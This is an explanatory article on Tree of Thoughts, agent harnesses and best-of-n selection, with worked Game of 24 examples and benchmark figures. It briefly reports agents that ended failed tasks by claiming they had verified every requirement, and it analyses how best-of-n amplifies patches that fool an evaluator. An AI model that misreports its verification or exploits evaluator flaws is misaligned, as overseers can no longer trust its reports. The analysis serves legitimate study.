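# Tree of Thoughts and search-based reasoning in language model agents

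## How an agent chooses its next action

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. The model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The agent normally doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Its behaviour can still vary a lot, because the program around the model determines how it draws text from the model's probabilities, how many times, and which of the results it acts on. Most agents write one line of reasoning and then act on it. Search-based methods, such as Tree of Thoughts (2023), have the model generate several thoughts, actions or whole attempts, score them, drop the weak ones and continue from the rest.

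### The agent loop

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives a language model bug reports from popular Python projects and a small set of commands for working on the code. In one example, the agent has opened a 3,093-line file from an algebra library, and the system returns a short window of the file as text. This text is the observation. The visible lines sort equations into types, and one condition is too loose. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, saying that the code must check that all the powers are equal. Then it writes an action, a command that replaces lines 404 to 407. The system executes the command and returns the same window with the changed lines, which is the new observation. From there, an agent would typically run a script that reproduces the bug, read the output, and edit again if the bug persists. Yang and colleagues found that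 after an opening phase of reproducing and locating the problem, agents spent most turns editing and running code. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an agent receives an observation oₜ at step t. Its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) contains all its observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible action aₜ in that context. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions to include any piece of language, and calls an action of this new kind a thought. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, so the model can build on it in what it writes next.

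Writing out its reasoning helps a model even when it has no action to take, as Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In their opening example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a worked example that gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the worked example spelled out the arithmetic, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. Reasoning written in one continuous sequence before the answer or action is called a chain of thought. The gain did not come from extra length alone, since the model scored about the same when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning as when it wrote only the answer. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did no better.

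ReAct alternates thoughts with actions, and it fails in different ways from chain of thought. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of wrong answers by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, since ReAct could look things up. But faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought.

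The explanation for the early gains from ReAct prompts is open to dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the prompts on a text-based household game and found that success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could reduce it. But most agents still follow the ReAct loop of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finding the Right Fit*.

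### One set of weights, many behaviours

The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the program that runs the agent's loop, calls the tools and carries out any search. The *base policy* is the probability the model gives each possible next action when the harness samples it once in the ordinary way. The *inference procedure* is everything the harness does with the fixed model between receiving an observation and executing the next action, whether that is taking one sample or searching through hundreds. The *effective action distribution* is the probability that the whole agent, model plus inference procedure, executes each action in a given situation. It is the same as the base policy when the harness takes one ordinary sample, but can differ under any other procedure.

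In a made-up example, halfway through a bug fix, the base policy gives probability 0.5 to editing the file again, 0.3 to running the tests and 0.2 to submitting the work as finished. If the agent samples one action, its choices over many runs will roughly match those proportions. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, produces the same action every time. That action is most likely the edit, but not certainly, because an action is many tokens long and the most probable one can begin with an unlikely token. A chain of thought changes the context that the action follows from, so a written reminder that nobody has run the tests since the last edit could raise the probability of testing well above 0.3. The harness could also sample three actions independently and run the one ranked highest by an evaluator, the component that scores candidates. If the evaluator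 always ranks testing above editing and editing above submitting, the agent runs the tests about 66% of the time and submits less than 1% of the time.

Yao and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the ReAct experiments, using a single frozen model, PaLM-540B. On HotpotQA, the model answered 28.7% of questions correctly when it replied directly and 29.4% with one chain of thought. Sampling 21 chains and keeping the most frequent answer raised accuracy to 33.4%. On FEVER, a benchmark of factual claims to check, the three methods scored 57.1%, 56.3% and 60.4%. A single chain therefore made little difference on either task and slightly lowered accuracy on FEVER. Voting scored about four points higher than a single chain on both tasks but required 21 times as many samples.

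The harness also affects an agent's performance by determining what the model can read and which commands it can issue. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bugs, it fixed 11% with only a Linux shell and 18% with their own commands for viewing, searching and editing files. The harness matters for much newer models too. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI.

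Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so some of that difference may be luck. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), which used 107 tasks with three runs of each, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in outcomes, the harness for 12%, the particular pairing of the two for another 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. Two harnesses can also reach similar totals by succeeding on different tasks. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), one Qwen model succeeded on 75 of 570 cases only under one harness and on 59 only under the other. Stronger models seem less sensitive to the harness, since models with higher average scores in *Harness-Bench* (2026) tended to show smaller differences between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). All these harnesses differ in tools, error messages and stopping rules at once, so the figures don't measure the value of any search method. They do support the working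 definition in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### Why a single pass is fragile

What a model writes early in its reasoning stays in the context, and later text builds on it. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how often early mistakes ruin the answer in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed after the first step, which can be as short as "4 + 9", so the answer would be wrong even if every later step were correct.

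Over a long task, small differences in the reliability of each step become large differences in the chance of success. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95 and errors cannot be undone, the probability that all twenty steps of a task succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 0.99 per step the figure is 82%, and at 0.90 it is 12%.

This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair errors. If an agent fixes a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step ends up right is 0.95 + 0.05r. With r = 0.8, the chance of getting all twenty steps right rises from 36% to 82%.

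Real trajectories fit the version with repair much better. Based on the totals Li and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra made about 41 model calls per task on Terminal-Bench 4 in the PI harness and about 189 in DeepSeek Harness. If each call succeeded 95% of the time and the agent repaired nothing, it should have solved around 12% of the tasks in PI and almost none in DeepSeek Harness, but it solved 60% and 52%. To reach those scores without repair, each call would have to succeed about 98.8% of the time in PI and about 99.7% in DeepSeek Harness. Either single calls are that reliable or the agent fixes many of its mistakes, and the transcripts suggest that it fixes many. In ten pairs of matched runs covering five models, Li and colleagues coded 192 failure signals, such as error messages. The model started the response on its own in 180 of them. Its most common response was a diagnosis or a targeted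 patch, which resolved the problem in 116 of 133 cases.

Those errors all produced a signal, but an agent can't repair an error it never learns about. Li and colleagues describe two runs of the model Kimi K3 on the same image-editing task. In both, the model launched a script that left the image editor waiting for input indefinitely. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout, and the model found the cause and finished the job in 11 minutes. The other harness set no limit, so the model received no response and the run hung until its 40-minute deadline. Self-checking doesn't reliably reveal errors either. Li and colleagues also reviewed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that the same model failed, and 35 had ended with a report stating that the agent had verified every requirement.

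One error can also make later errors more likely, which the assumption of independent steps ignores. In the older GPT-4 Turbo runs, Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance once one edit had failed. Strings of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved bugs. The 36% figure is therefore much too low for mistakes that produce a clear error message, but it is a reasonable warning about mistakes that produce no error message or can't be undone.

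### Searching instead of committing

Another way to recover from a bad step is to go back and take a different one. This idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described problem solving as generating possibilities and evaluating partial solutions. They supported this account with the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Researchers now picture the process as a tree. A state is a partial solution, a branch is a step from one state to another, a heuristic is a rule of thumb for guessing which states are worth pursuing, and backtracking means returning to an earlier state when the current one leads nowhere. Heuristics are essential because trees grow so fast that ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ paths. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in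 a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, about half of those in under a minute each. The main exhaustive method that Newell and colleagues could devise would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that their program proved in a few minutes. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the problem plus the thoughts so far, and the model proposes the next steps and often supplies the heuristic as well. Unlike in classical search, querying the model twice for next steps from the same state gives different ones.

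In an agent, search can work at three levels.

| Level | What branches | What the evaluator scores | Effect on the world outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts before an action | Pieces of reasoning | Partial lines of reasoning | None until the agent executes the action it settles on |
| Candidate actions at one step | Proposed next actions | The proposals, or the states they lead to | None if scoring comes before execution; real or simulated changes if the harness tries candidates out |
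| Complete attempts | Whole trajectories | The finished result, or the record of the attempt | Every attempt acts on the world or on a copy of it |

To fix the bug in the algebra library, an agent searching over thoughts would draft several diagnoses and develop only the promising ones before any command touches the file. This search can't break anything, but the evaluator has only text to judge. An agent searching over candidate actions would write several versions of the edit to lines 404 to 407 and pick one. The harness could also apply each version in a scratch copy, run the tests, and continue from the best result. The evaluator would then have test results to judge, provided the harness can restore the earlier state whenever it backtracks.

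Searching over complete attempts would mean fixing the bug from scratch several times, in separate copies of the code, and submitting one of the patches. The patches usually differ. When Yang and colleagues ran the same agent six times, its overall success rate changed little, but the set of bugs it fixed varied considerably. Attempts can also come one after another, each revising the last. Sharon calls this iterative repair and distinguishes it from Tree of Thoughts, which builds a solution piece by piece.

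A folder of code is easy to copy and reset, but a payment or a sent email is hard to undo. An agent that handles payments or emails can therefore search freely only over its thoughts and over actions it has not yet executed, unless it can try actions in a simulator.

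## How Tree of Thoughts works

Yao and colleagues presented *Tree of Thoughts*, a method that searches over thoughts alone, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. Users of the method choose how to divide the problem into thoughts, how to generate candidate thoughts, how to evaluate the partial solutions they lead to, and in what order to search. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 both generated and scored the thoughts, using different prompts for each task.

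### Dividing the problem and generating thoughts

In a chain of thought, the model writes until it reaches an answer, and a step may be a phrase or a paragraph. In Tree of Thoughts, a person decides beforehand what counts as one thought. Yao and colleagues chose one equation for the Game of 24, one filled-in word for a crossword, and a short plan for a creative writing task. A thought must be small enough for the model to produce several good, different versions of it, which rules out a whole book, and big enough for an evaluator to judge, which rules out a single token.

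A state is the problem x plus the thoughts so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. To get k candidates for the next thought, the harness can sample the model k times independently from p(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ), the distribution that an ordinary chain of thought would draw from at that point. Or it can make one call with a prompt that asks for a list, so that the model writes each candidate with the earlier ones in its context. Yao and colleagues recommend independent samples for long thoughts, since two sampled paragraphs will rarely be the same, and a list for short thoughts, since independent samples of a single equation would often repeat.

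Sharon is less keen on lists. Models trained to follow instructions tend to settle on a few highly probable lines of reasoning, and he expects a list to vary less in meaning than independent samples do. The two positions are compatible because a list prevents literal repeats, which are most of the problem when a thought is one equation, but does not guarantee different ideas when a thought is a paragraph.

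*Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a reimplementation with commentary, reprints the original prompts for the Game of 24. The prompt that generates thoughts gives one worked example, which lists eight possible equations for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, and then gives the current numbers. It doesn't include the target of 24, so the model only lists legal moves, and the evaluator has to steer the search toward 24.

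### Scoring the states

Earlier search programs used heuristics that were either written by people, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or learned through training, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Yao and colleagues instead prompt the language model to reason about a state in words and then judge it.

The model can score each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label. In the Game of 24 the labels are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" (the released prompt uses "likely" instead of "maybe"). The examples in the prompt show a few quick trials with the remaining numbers. The pair 10 and 14 is labelled "sure" because 10 + 14 = 24, and 1, 3 and 3 are "impossible" because they are all too small. The numbers 5, 7 and 8 are "likely" because two trials give 20 and 21 and the numbers are in a reasonable range. The labels are rough, since no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24, while 5, 6 and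 6, which are also labelled "likely", do make it (5 × 6 − 6).

The harness samples three labels for each state and adds up their values, counting 20 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0.001 for "impossible". A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" labels therefore scores 20.002, while a state with three "maybe" labels scores only 3.

Some states, such as a plan for a coherent passage, are hard to score on their own. For these, the harness puts all the candidates in one prompt and asks the model to pick the most promising. It repeats the vote several times and counts the results. As Sharon points out, a vote doesn't score candidates on a common scale, so the harness can't use it to compare candidates from separate votes.

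### Two search orders

Breadth-first search extends every state it has kept by one thought at each step. T is the number of steps, k is the number of candidates per state, and b is the breadth, or the number of states kept at each step.

```
breadth_first(problem, T, k, b):
    kept = [problem]
    repeat T times:
        candidates = []
        for each state in kept:
            for each thought in generate(state, k):
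                add (state + thought) to candidates
        score every state in candidates
        kept = the b highest-scoring states in candidates
    best = the highest-scoring state in kept
    return the answer the model writes from best
```

The harness prunes the states outside the top b, abandoning those branches because their scores are low and never exploring anything below them. Search researchers call this procedure beam search. Sharon stresses that a pruned state can never return. The method keeps several options open, but it does not backtrack.

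Depth-first search follows the most promising thought as deep as it can. The harness starts the search at step t = 1, with only the problem as the state.

```
depth_first(state, t, T, k, threshold):
    if t > T:
        record the answer the model writes from state
        return
    for each thought in generate(state, k), most promising first:
        next = state + thought
        if score(next) > threshold:
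            depth_first(next, t + 1, T, k, threshold)
```

Here pruning depends on a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. The search backtracks when the loop runs out of thoughts or every remaining thought scores too low. The function then returns to the state above, which still has untried thoughts. Nothing in the procedure limits the total work, so in practice the harness also needs a cap on the number of steps.

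Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for trees at most three levels deep, and depth-first search for crosswords, whose trees are up to ten levels deep. Sharon found the same pattern in later systems. These systems rank many partial solutions against each other when solutions are short. For longer solutions, they tend to complete one path before comparing it with anything.

### The Game of 24 on 4, 9, 10 and 13

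Each thought is one equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so three equations reduce four numbers to one. If the smaller number is always subtracted from the larger, this input has 30 possible first equations: six pairs of numbers, with a sum, a difference, a product and two quotients for each. Only 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4, 13 − 10 = 3 and 9 + 10 = 19 can still lead to 24. After each of these, only one second equation works, and it always leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. A single chain that begins with any of the other 26 equations cannot succeed unless the model detects the mistake and starts again.

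Suppose the model lists eight first equations and the harness keeps five. The labels below are made up, but the scoring rule is from the released code.

| First equation | Numbers left | Three sampled labels | Score | Harness | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | keeps | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, maybe | 41 | keeps | yes |
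| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | keeps | yes |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | keeps | no |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2.001 | keeps | no |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | drops | yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | drops | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | drops | no |

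The search discards the state 10, 13, 13 because quick trials overshoot, giving 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39. It discards 4, 13, 19 for a similar reason, but this is a mistake, since (19 − 13) × 4 = 24. The mistake does no harm because three other states that can reach 24 survive. Two states that cannot reach 24 also survive, but they only waste some computation at the next level.

At the second level, the harness expands all five states. From 4, 4, 10, the equation 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6. The equations 13 − 9 = 4 from 6, 9, 13 and 9 − 3 = 6 from 3, 4, 9 leave the same pair. From 6, 9, 13, the equation 13 − 6 = 7 leaves 7 and 9, which the harness drops because they make only 16, 2, 63 or a fraction. With two numbers left, the model can try every operation, so its labels become much more reliable. Three of the five places hold the same position because the search treats a state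 as the sequence of thoughts that led to it. Recognising such duplicates would save a lot of work, but Sharon lists doing so reliably as an open problem.

At the third level, the search keeps 4 × 6 = 24 and discards 4 + 6 = 10. A final call to the model combines the three equations into one answer, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. This input is also one of the worked examples in the prompt for that call, so it would be a poor test of the method.

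### What each method can take back

The usual alternatives to a tree differ mainly in when they commit to a choice. The table gives GPT-4's success rate on the Game of 24 for each method Yao and colleagues tested.

| Method | What it commits to, and when | What it can take back | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | Each token as the model writes it | Nothing, though the model can write a correction | 4% |
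| Majority vote over 100 chains | Each chain as above, then the most frequent answer | Whole chains, but no step inside a chain | 9% |
| Iterative refinement, up to 10 rounds | A complete answer in each round | The whole answer, by writing a new one | 27% |
| Tree, breadth-first, one state kept | One state per level, after scoring | Nothing once the harness has ranked a level | 45% |
| Tree, breadth-first, five states kept | Five states per level, after scoring | A branch, if another surviving branch does better | 74% |
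| Tree, depth-first | One branch, until it finishes or scores too low | Any step, by returning to an earlier state | Used only for crosswords |

Majority vote does badly here because it relies on correct answers agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do. When 96 chains in 100 are wrong, the most frequent equation is usually wrong too. Refinement had an advantage over the tree because the harness checked each answer and started another round only if the answer was wrong. Refinement still solved only about a third as many puzzles as the tree with five states.

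### Results with GPT-4 in 2023

The test set was 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 sorted from easy to hard by how long people take to solve them. A solution had to be a valid equation that equals 24 and uses each given number exactly once. Asking GPT-4 for the answer directly, with no written steps, worked 7.3% of the time, slightly more often than chain-of-thought prompting.

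The biggest jump, from 4% to 45%, came with a breadth of one. That tree follows a single line of reasoning, as a chain does, but chooses each step from a scored list. This fits the finding that about 60% of chains had already failed after their first equation. Keeping five states at each level instead of one added another 29 percentage points.

Comparing the tree with a single chain overstates the benefit of search, because the tree does far more computation. Yao and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 chains per puzzle and used oracle selection, which counts a puzzle as solved if any sample is correct. This upper bound was 49%. In most tasks the correct sample is harder to identify, but a few lines of code can check an answer to the Game of 24, so 49% is achievable without a tree. The gain from search is therefore closer to 25 percentage points than to 70.

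The 49% is also surprisingly low, because if every puzzle had the same 4% chance of being solved by a chain, 100 chains would solve 98% of the puzzles at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). GPT-4's successes must have been concentrated on some puzzles, and for about half of all the puzzles it almost never wrote a correct chain. Sampling more chains helps little with those puzzles. The tree can help because it breaks each puzzle into small decisions that GPT-4 could often get right.

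According to the paper's appendix, the tree generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, roughly 80 times as many as a single chain, while 100 chains generated 6,700. The tree cost $0.74 per puzzle and the 100 chains cost $0.47. At the prices implied by the table's other rows, however, the tree's token counts would come to only about $0.38. The table most likely understates the tree's input tokens, since the harness has to send a prompt with each of its many calls. Yao and colleagues estimate that the method generally generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a chain of thought.

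**Crosswords.** The test set had only 20 crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. At each state the harness turned the words already on the board into letter patterns for the remaining clues. The model proposed words with a confidence level for each, and the harness sorted them into a queue. The model then checked whether each remaining clue still had a possible answer, and if any did not, the harness pruned the state and backtracked. Thoughts could not change letters already on the board. After at most 100 steps the harness output the deepest board it had reached.

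| Version | Correct letters | Correct words | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, oracle choice of board | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Without backtracking, the tree got barely more words right than a chain, even though it could overwrite earlier words. Pruning also helped on average, but it removed some solvable boards because GPT-4 sometimes judged correct but rare words impossible. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the correct solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal version had failed to solve within its 100 steps. But it output only one of those four solutions, because it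 returned the deepest board, which was the wrong one in the other three cases. The normal version reached seven solutions and returned only four for the same reason.

**Creative writing.** The model had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence, and the four sentences were unrelated. With Tree of Thoughts, it sampled five plans and voted for one, then sampled five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 graded the passages for coherence from 1 to 10, giving the tree an average of 7.56, a chain of thought 6.93 and a direct answer 6.19. Some of the authors also compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. Iterative refinement raised the direct answer's score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's, and refining the tree's output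 raised its score to 7.91. Refinement suits writing better than equations because a draft passage usually leaves the model more to improve than a wrong equation does.

On tasks that GPT-4 already did well, Tree of Thoughts added little. It raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Each test had 100 questions, so the gains were four questions and one question, and either could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues suspected that StrategyQA was limited by the model's knowledge, which searching over its own thoughts can't fix.

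GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles with Tree of Thoughts and 3% with chain-of-thought prompting. To find out what held it back, Yao and colleagues split generating and scoring thoughts between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When GPT-4 generated the thoughts and GPT-3.5 scored them, the success rate was 64%, not far below the 74% that GPT-4 achieved alone. When GPT-3.5 generated them and GPT-4 scored them, the rate was 31%. GPT-4 could choose only among the steps that GPT-3.5 proposed. On this puzzle, generating thoughts was harder than scoring them, even though it consisted only of listing correct arithmetic.

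All of these figures describe GPT-4 as it was in May 2023, before there were models trained to try alternatives within their own reasoning.

### How much training the gain was worth

Another way to measure a technique's benefit is to estimate how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for a range of techniques that improve an already trained model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. For chain-of-thought prompting, they found a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks.

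They gave no figure for Tree of Thoughts because there was not enough data, but they did estimate how much computation it used on the Game of 24. The search visited about 70 states per puzzle and made about four model calls per state, one to expand it and three to score it. They concluded that the search probably used more than 100 times as much computation as a single chain.

A shortcut that Davidson and colleagues applied to another search method still gives a rough lower bound on the gain from the tree. GPT-3.5 with that method beat GPT-4 without it on a set of programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train, so they concluded that the method's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. The same reasoning puts the gain from the tree above tenfold on the Game of 24, where GPT-3.5 with a tree scored 19% and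 GPT-4 without one scored 7.3%. But that is for one puzzle, while a tenfold increase in training computation would improve a model at nearly everything.

### What the puzzles have that agent tasks lack

Yao and colleagues described their three tasks as relatively simple, and the Game of 24 suits tree search especially well. A solution takes only three steps, and the rules define what counts as a step. Most importantly, a state is easy to check, because whether 24 is still reachable depends only on the numbers left over. Each puzzle has at most 30 × 15 × 5 = 2,250 sequences of equations, so an ordinary program could try them all in a moment. The puzzle's purpose is to test whether a language model can search.

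Few agent tasks have all of these properties. Sharon puts the typical solution at 20 to 50 actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent can type any search query, so there is no list of legal moves to choose from. In programming, tests can check finished code, but nobody has defined what one step is or how many a solution should take. Partial solutions are also harder to check. For the algebra bug in the previous section, the evaluator would have only the wording of a diagnosis to judge. An error in that judgment would be harder to notice than an arithmetic error, and the search could use its whole budget developing a plausible wrong diagnosis.

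Even in the puzzles, the evaluator's scores were guesses. None of the dozen or so implementations Sharon surveyed computes scores from an explicit model of the problem, even for tasks where a program easily could. They use exact checks, if at all, only to verify finished solutions or reject illegal steps.

### Variations on the method

Jieyi Long independently developed a similar idea at about the same time in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (2023). In Long's system, a program outside the model checks partial solutions to Sudoku puzzles and decides when to backtrack. In *Graph of Thoughts* (2023), Besta and colleagues let the harness merge several thoughts into one, which a tree doesn't allow. This suits problems like sorting, where the model can sort parts of a list separately and then combine them.

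Sharon's comparison with classical heuristic search shows which parts of it Tree of Thoughts leaves out. The A* algorithm ranks each state by f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution. Most Tree of Thoughts systems have no meaningful g, and the evaluator's score is a guess at the chance of success, so it can't simply replace h. Two recent systems run A* over a model's reasoning, but they also estimate h with a model, so they don't have this guarantee.

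Levin Tree Search, one of the systems in Sharon's survey, does not use a separate evaluator. Sharon and a colleague applied it to the Game of 24 in 2025. It expands states in order of d/π, where d is a state's depth and π is the probability the model gives to the thoughts leading to it, so short, probable lines of reasoning come first. If the model strongly prefers one thought at each step, the search behaves like depth-first search, and if it finds all thoughts about equally likely, the search behaves like breadth-first search. The weakness is that the method assumes probable reasoning is also correct, and the 60% of chains that failed at their first equation are a reason to doubt that.

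A tree can only help if its candidates differ. The usual way to make them differ is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, but Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) found in *STATe-of-Thoughts* that this works poorly. They had a Qwen model write eight responses to each of 100 creative prompts and counted the distinct ones. At a medium temperature, a one-level tree produced 2.3 distinct responses out of eight, fewer than the 2.6 from eight separate chains of thought.

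Their alternative branches over a fixed menu of templates. For each state, a controller picks several actions from the menu, such as making a claim by example or writing for a particular age group. The harness turns each action into an opening that the model has to continue, such as "For example". An evaluator then scores the results and keeps the best, as in the original method. The controller can also choose to finish early, so the depth need not be fixed in advance. At the same temperature, templates raised the number of distinct responses to 4.6 out of eight and also improved the quality scores. Putting the menu in the prompt of an ordinary tree raised the number only to 2.8, so most of the gain seems to have come from forcing the opening words.

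The templates also record what each branch tried. In a study of 5,000 generated arguments per topic, Bamberger and colleagues found that the order and combination of actions better predicted a language model's ranking of an argument than a list of the actions alone did. They used this to choose promising sequences that the search had not yet tried, and the resulting arguments beat randomly chosen ones in 79% of comparisons.

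The approach requires writing the start of the model's reply, which the APIs of the leading closed models don't allow. It also works only within a single reply and can't call tools, so in its current form it can vary how an agent reasons before an action but can't use the action's result.

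## How search changes the probability of each action

A harness may generate and score many candidate actions, but the agent executes only one at each step. The selection rule therefore changes the agent's behaviour by making some actions more likely than under the base policy and others less likely. For the simplest rules, a few lines of algebra give the resulting action distribution exactly.

In the bug-fixing example from the first section, the agent's base probabilities are 0.5 for editing again, 0.3 for running the tests and 0.2 for submitting. Suppose running the tests is the right action.

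### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n candidates independently from the base policy π and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Suppose the evaluator ranks all possible actions without ties. Let F(a) be the total base probability of action a and every action ranked below it, and let F⁻(a) be the total for the actions ranked below it only. The harness ends up with a or something worse exactly when all n candidates rank at or below a, which has probability F(a)ⁿ. It ends up with something strictly worse with probability F⁻(a)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that it executes a:

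πₙ(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The first section's figures for three samples follow from it. With testing ranked first and submitting last, the agent submits with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, edits with probability 0.7³ − 0.2³ = 0.335 and runs the tests with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. With the opposite ranking, the agent submits untested work 49% of the time and runs the tests less than 3% of the time.

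Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the formula as a product, which shows how much any action can gain:

πₙ(a) = π(a) × F(a)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), where r = F⁻(a)/F(a)

The factor F(a)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1 and shrinks quickly for badly ranked actions. The last factor is a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so it is at most n. Search can therefore make an action at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy. In the example, where n = 3, running the tests became 2.2 times as likely.

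This limit matters most for actions that the model almost never proposes. If the right action has a base probability of 0.1%, best-of-20 executes it at most 2% of the time, even with a perfect evaluator. This probability grows at most in proportion to the number of samples, so in practice sampling will almost never find an action that the model proposes once in a million attempts.

Tree search can find a correct solution more often than independent chains that generate the same number of thoughts, because it can select a good thought at each step before continuing. Suppose a solution needs three particular thoughts, each with probability 0.1 given the ones before it. A single chain finds all three with probability 0.001, so ten chains include a correct one about 1% of the time. If the harness instead samples ten thoughts at each step and a perfect evaluator picks the correct one whenever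 it appears, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and all three succeed about 28% of the time. This advantage depends on the evaluator recognising a good thought before there is a finished answer to check.

Best-of-n can also make a bad action up to n times as likely. Suppose 1% of the patches a model writes contain a flaw that leads the evaluator to rate them as excellent. A single sample has the flaw 1% of the time, the best-of-5 choice 4.9% and the best-of-100 choice 63%. More generally, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if an evaluator misjudges a small share of comparisons between typical samples, best-of-n can multiply that share by up to n. A larger n finds better candidates but also more of the evaluator's mistakes, so beyond some point extra candidates make the result worse.

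Sriraman and Block's remedy is to pick at random among the top-scoring 1/M of the candidates. No action can then become more than about M times as likely as in a single sample, however many candidates the harness draws. With 100 candidates and a random pick from the top 20, the agent would submit the flawed patch about 5% of the time instead of 63%. This protects against choosing too large an n, but it isn't a better method in general. Sriraman and Block also prove that if success is measured by how often the output beats a single sample, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best any procedure can do by sampling and scoring alone.

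### How far best-of-n moves the agent

The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, it is the average of log(πₙ(a)/π(a)) over the actions the agent now executes. Each term is the logarithm of how many times more likely that action has become. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

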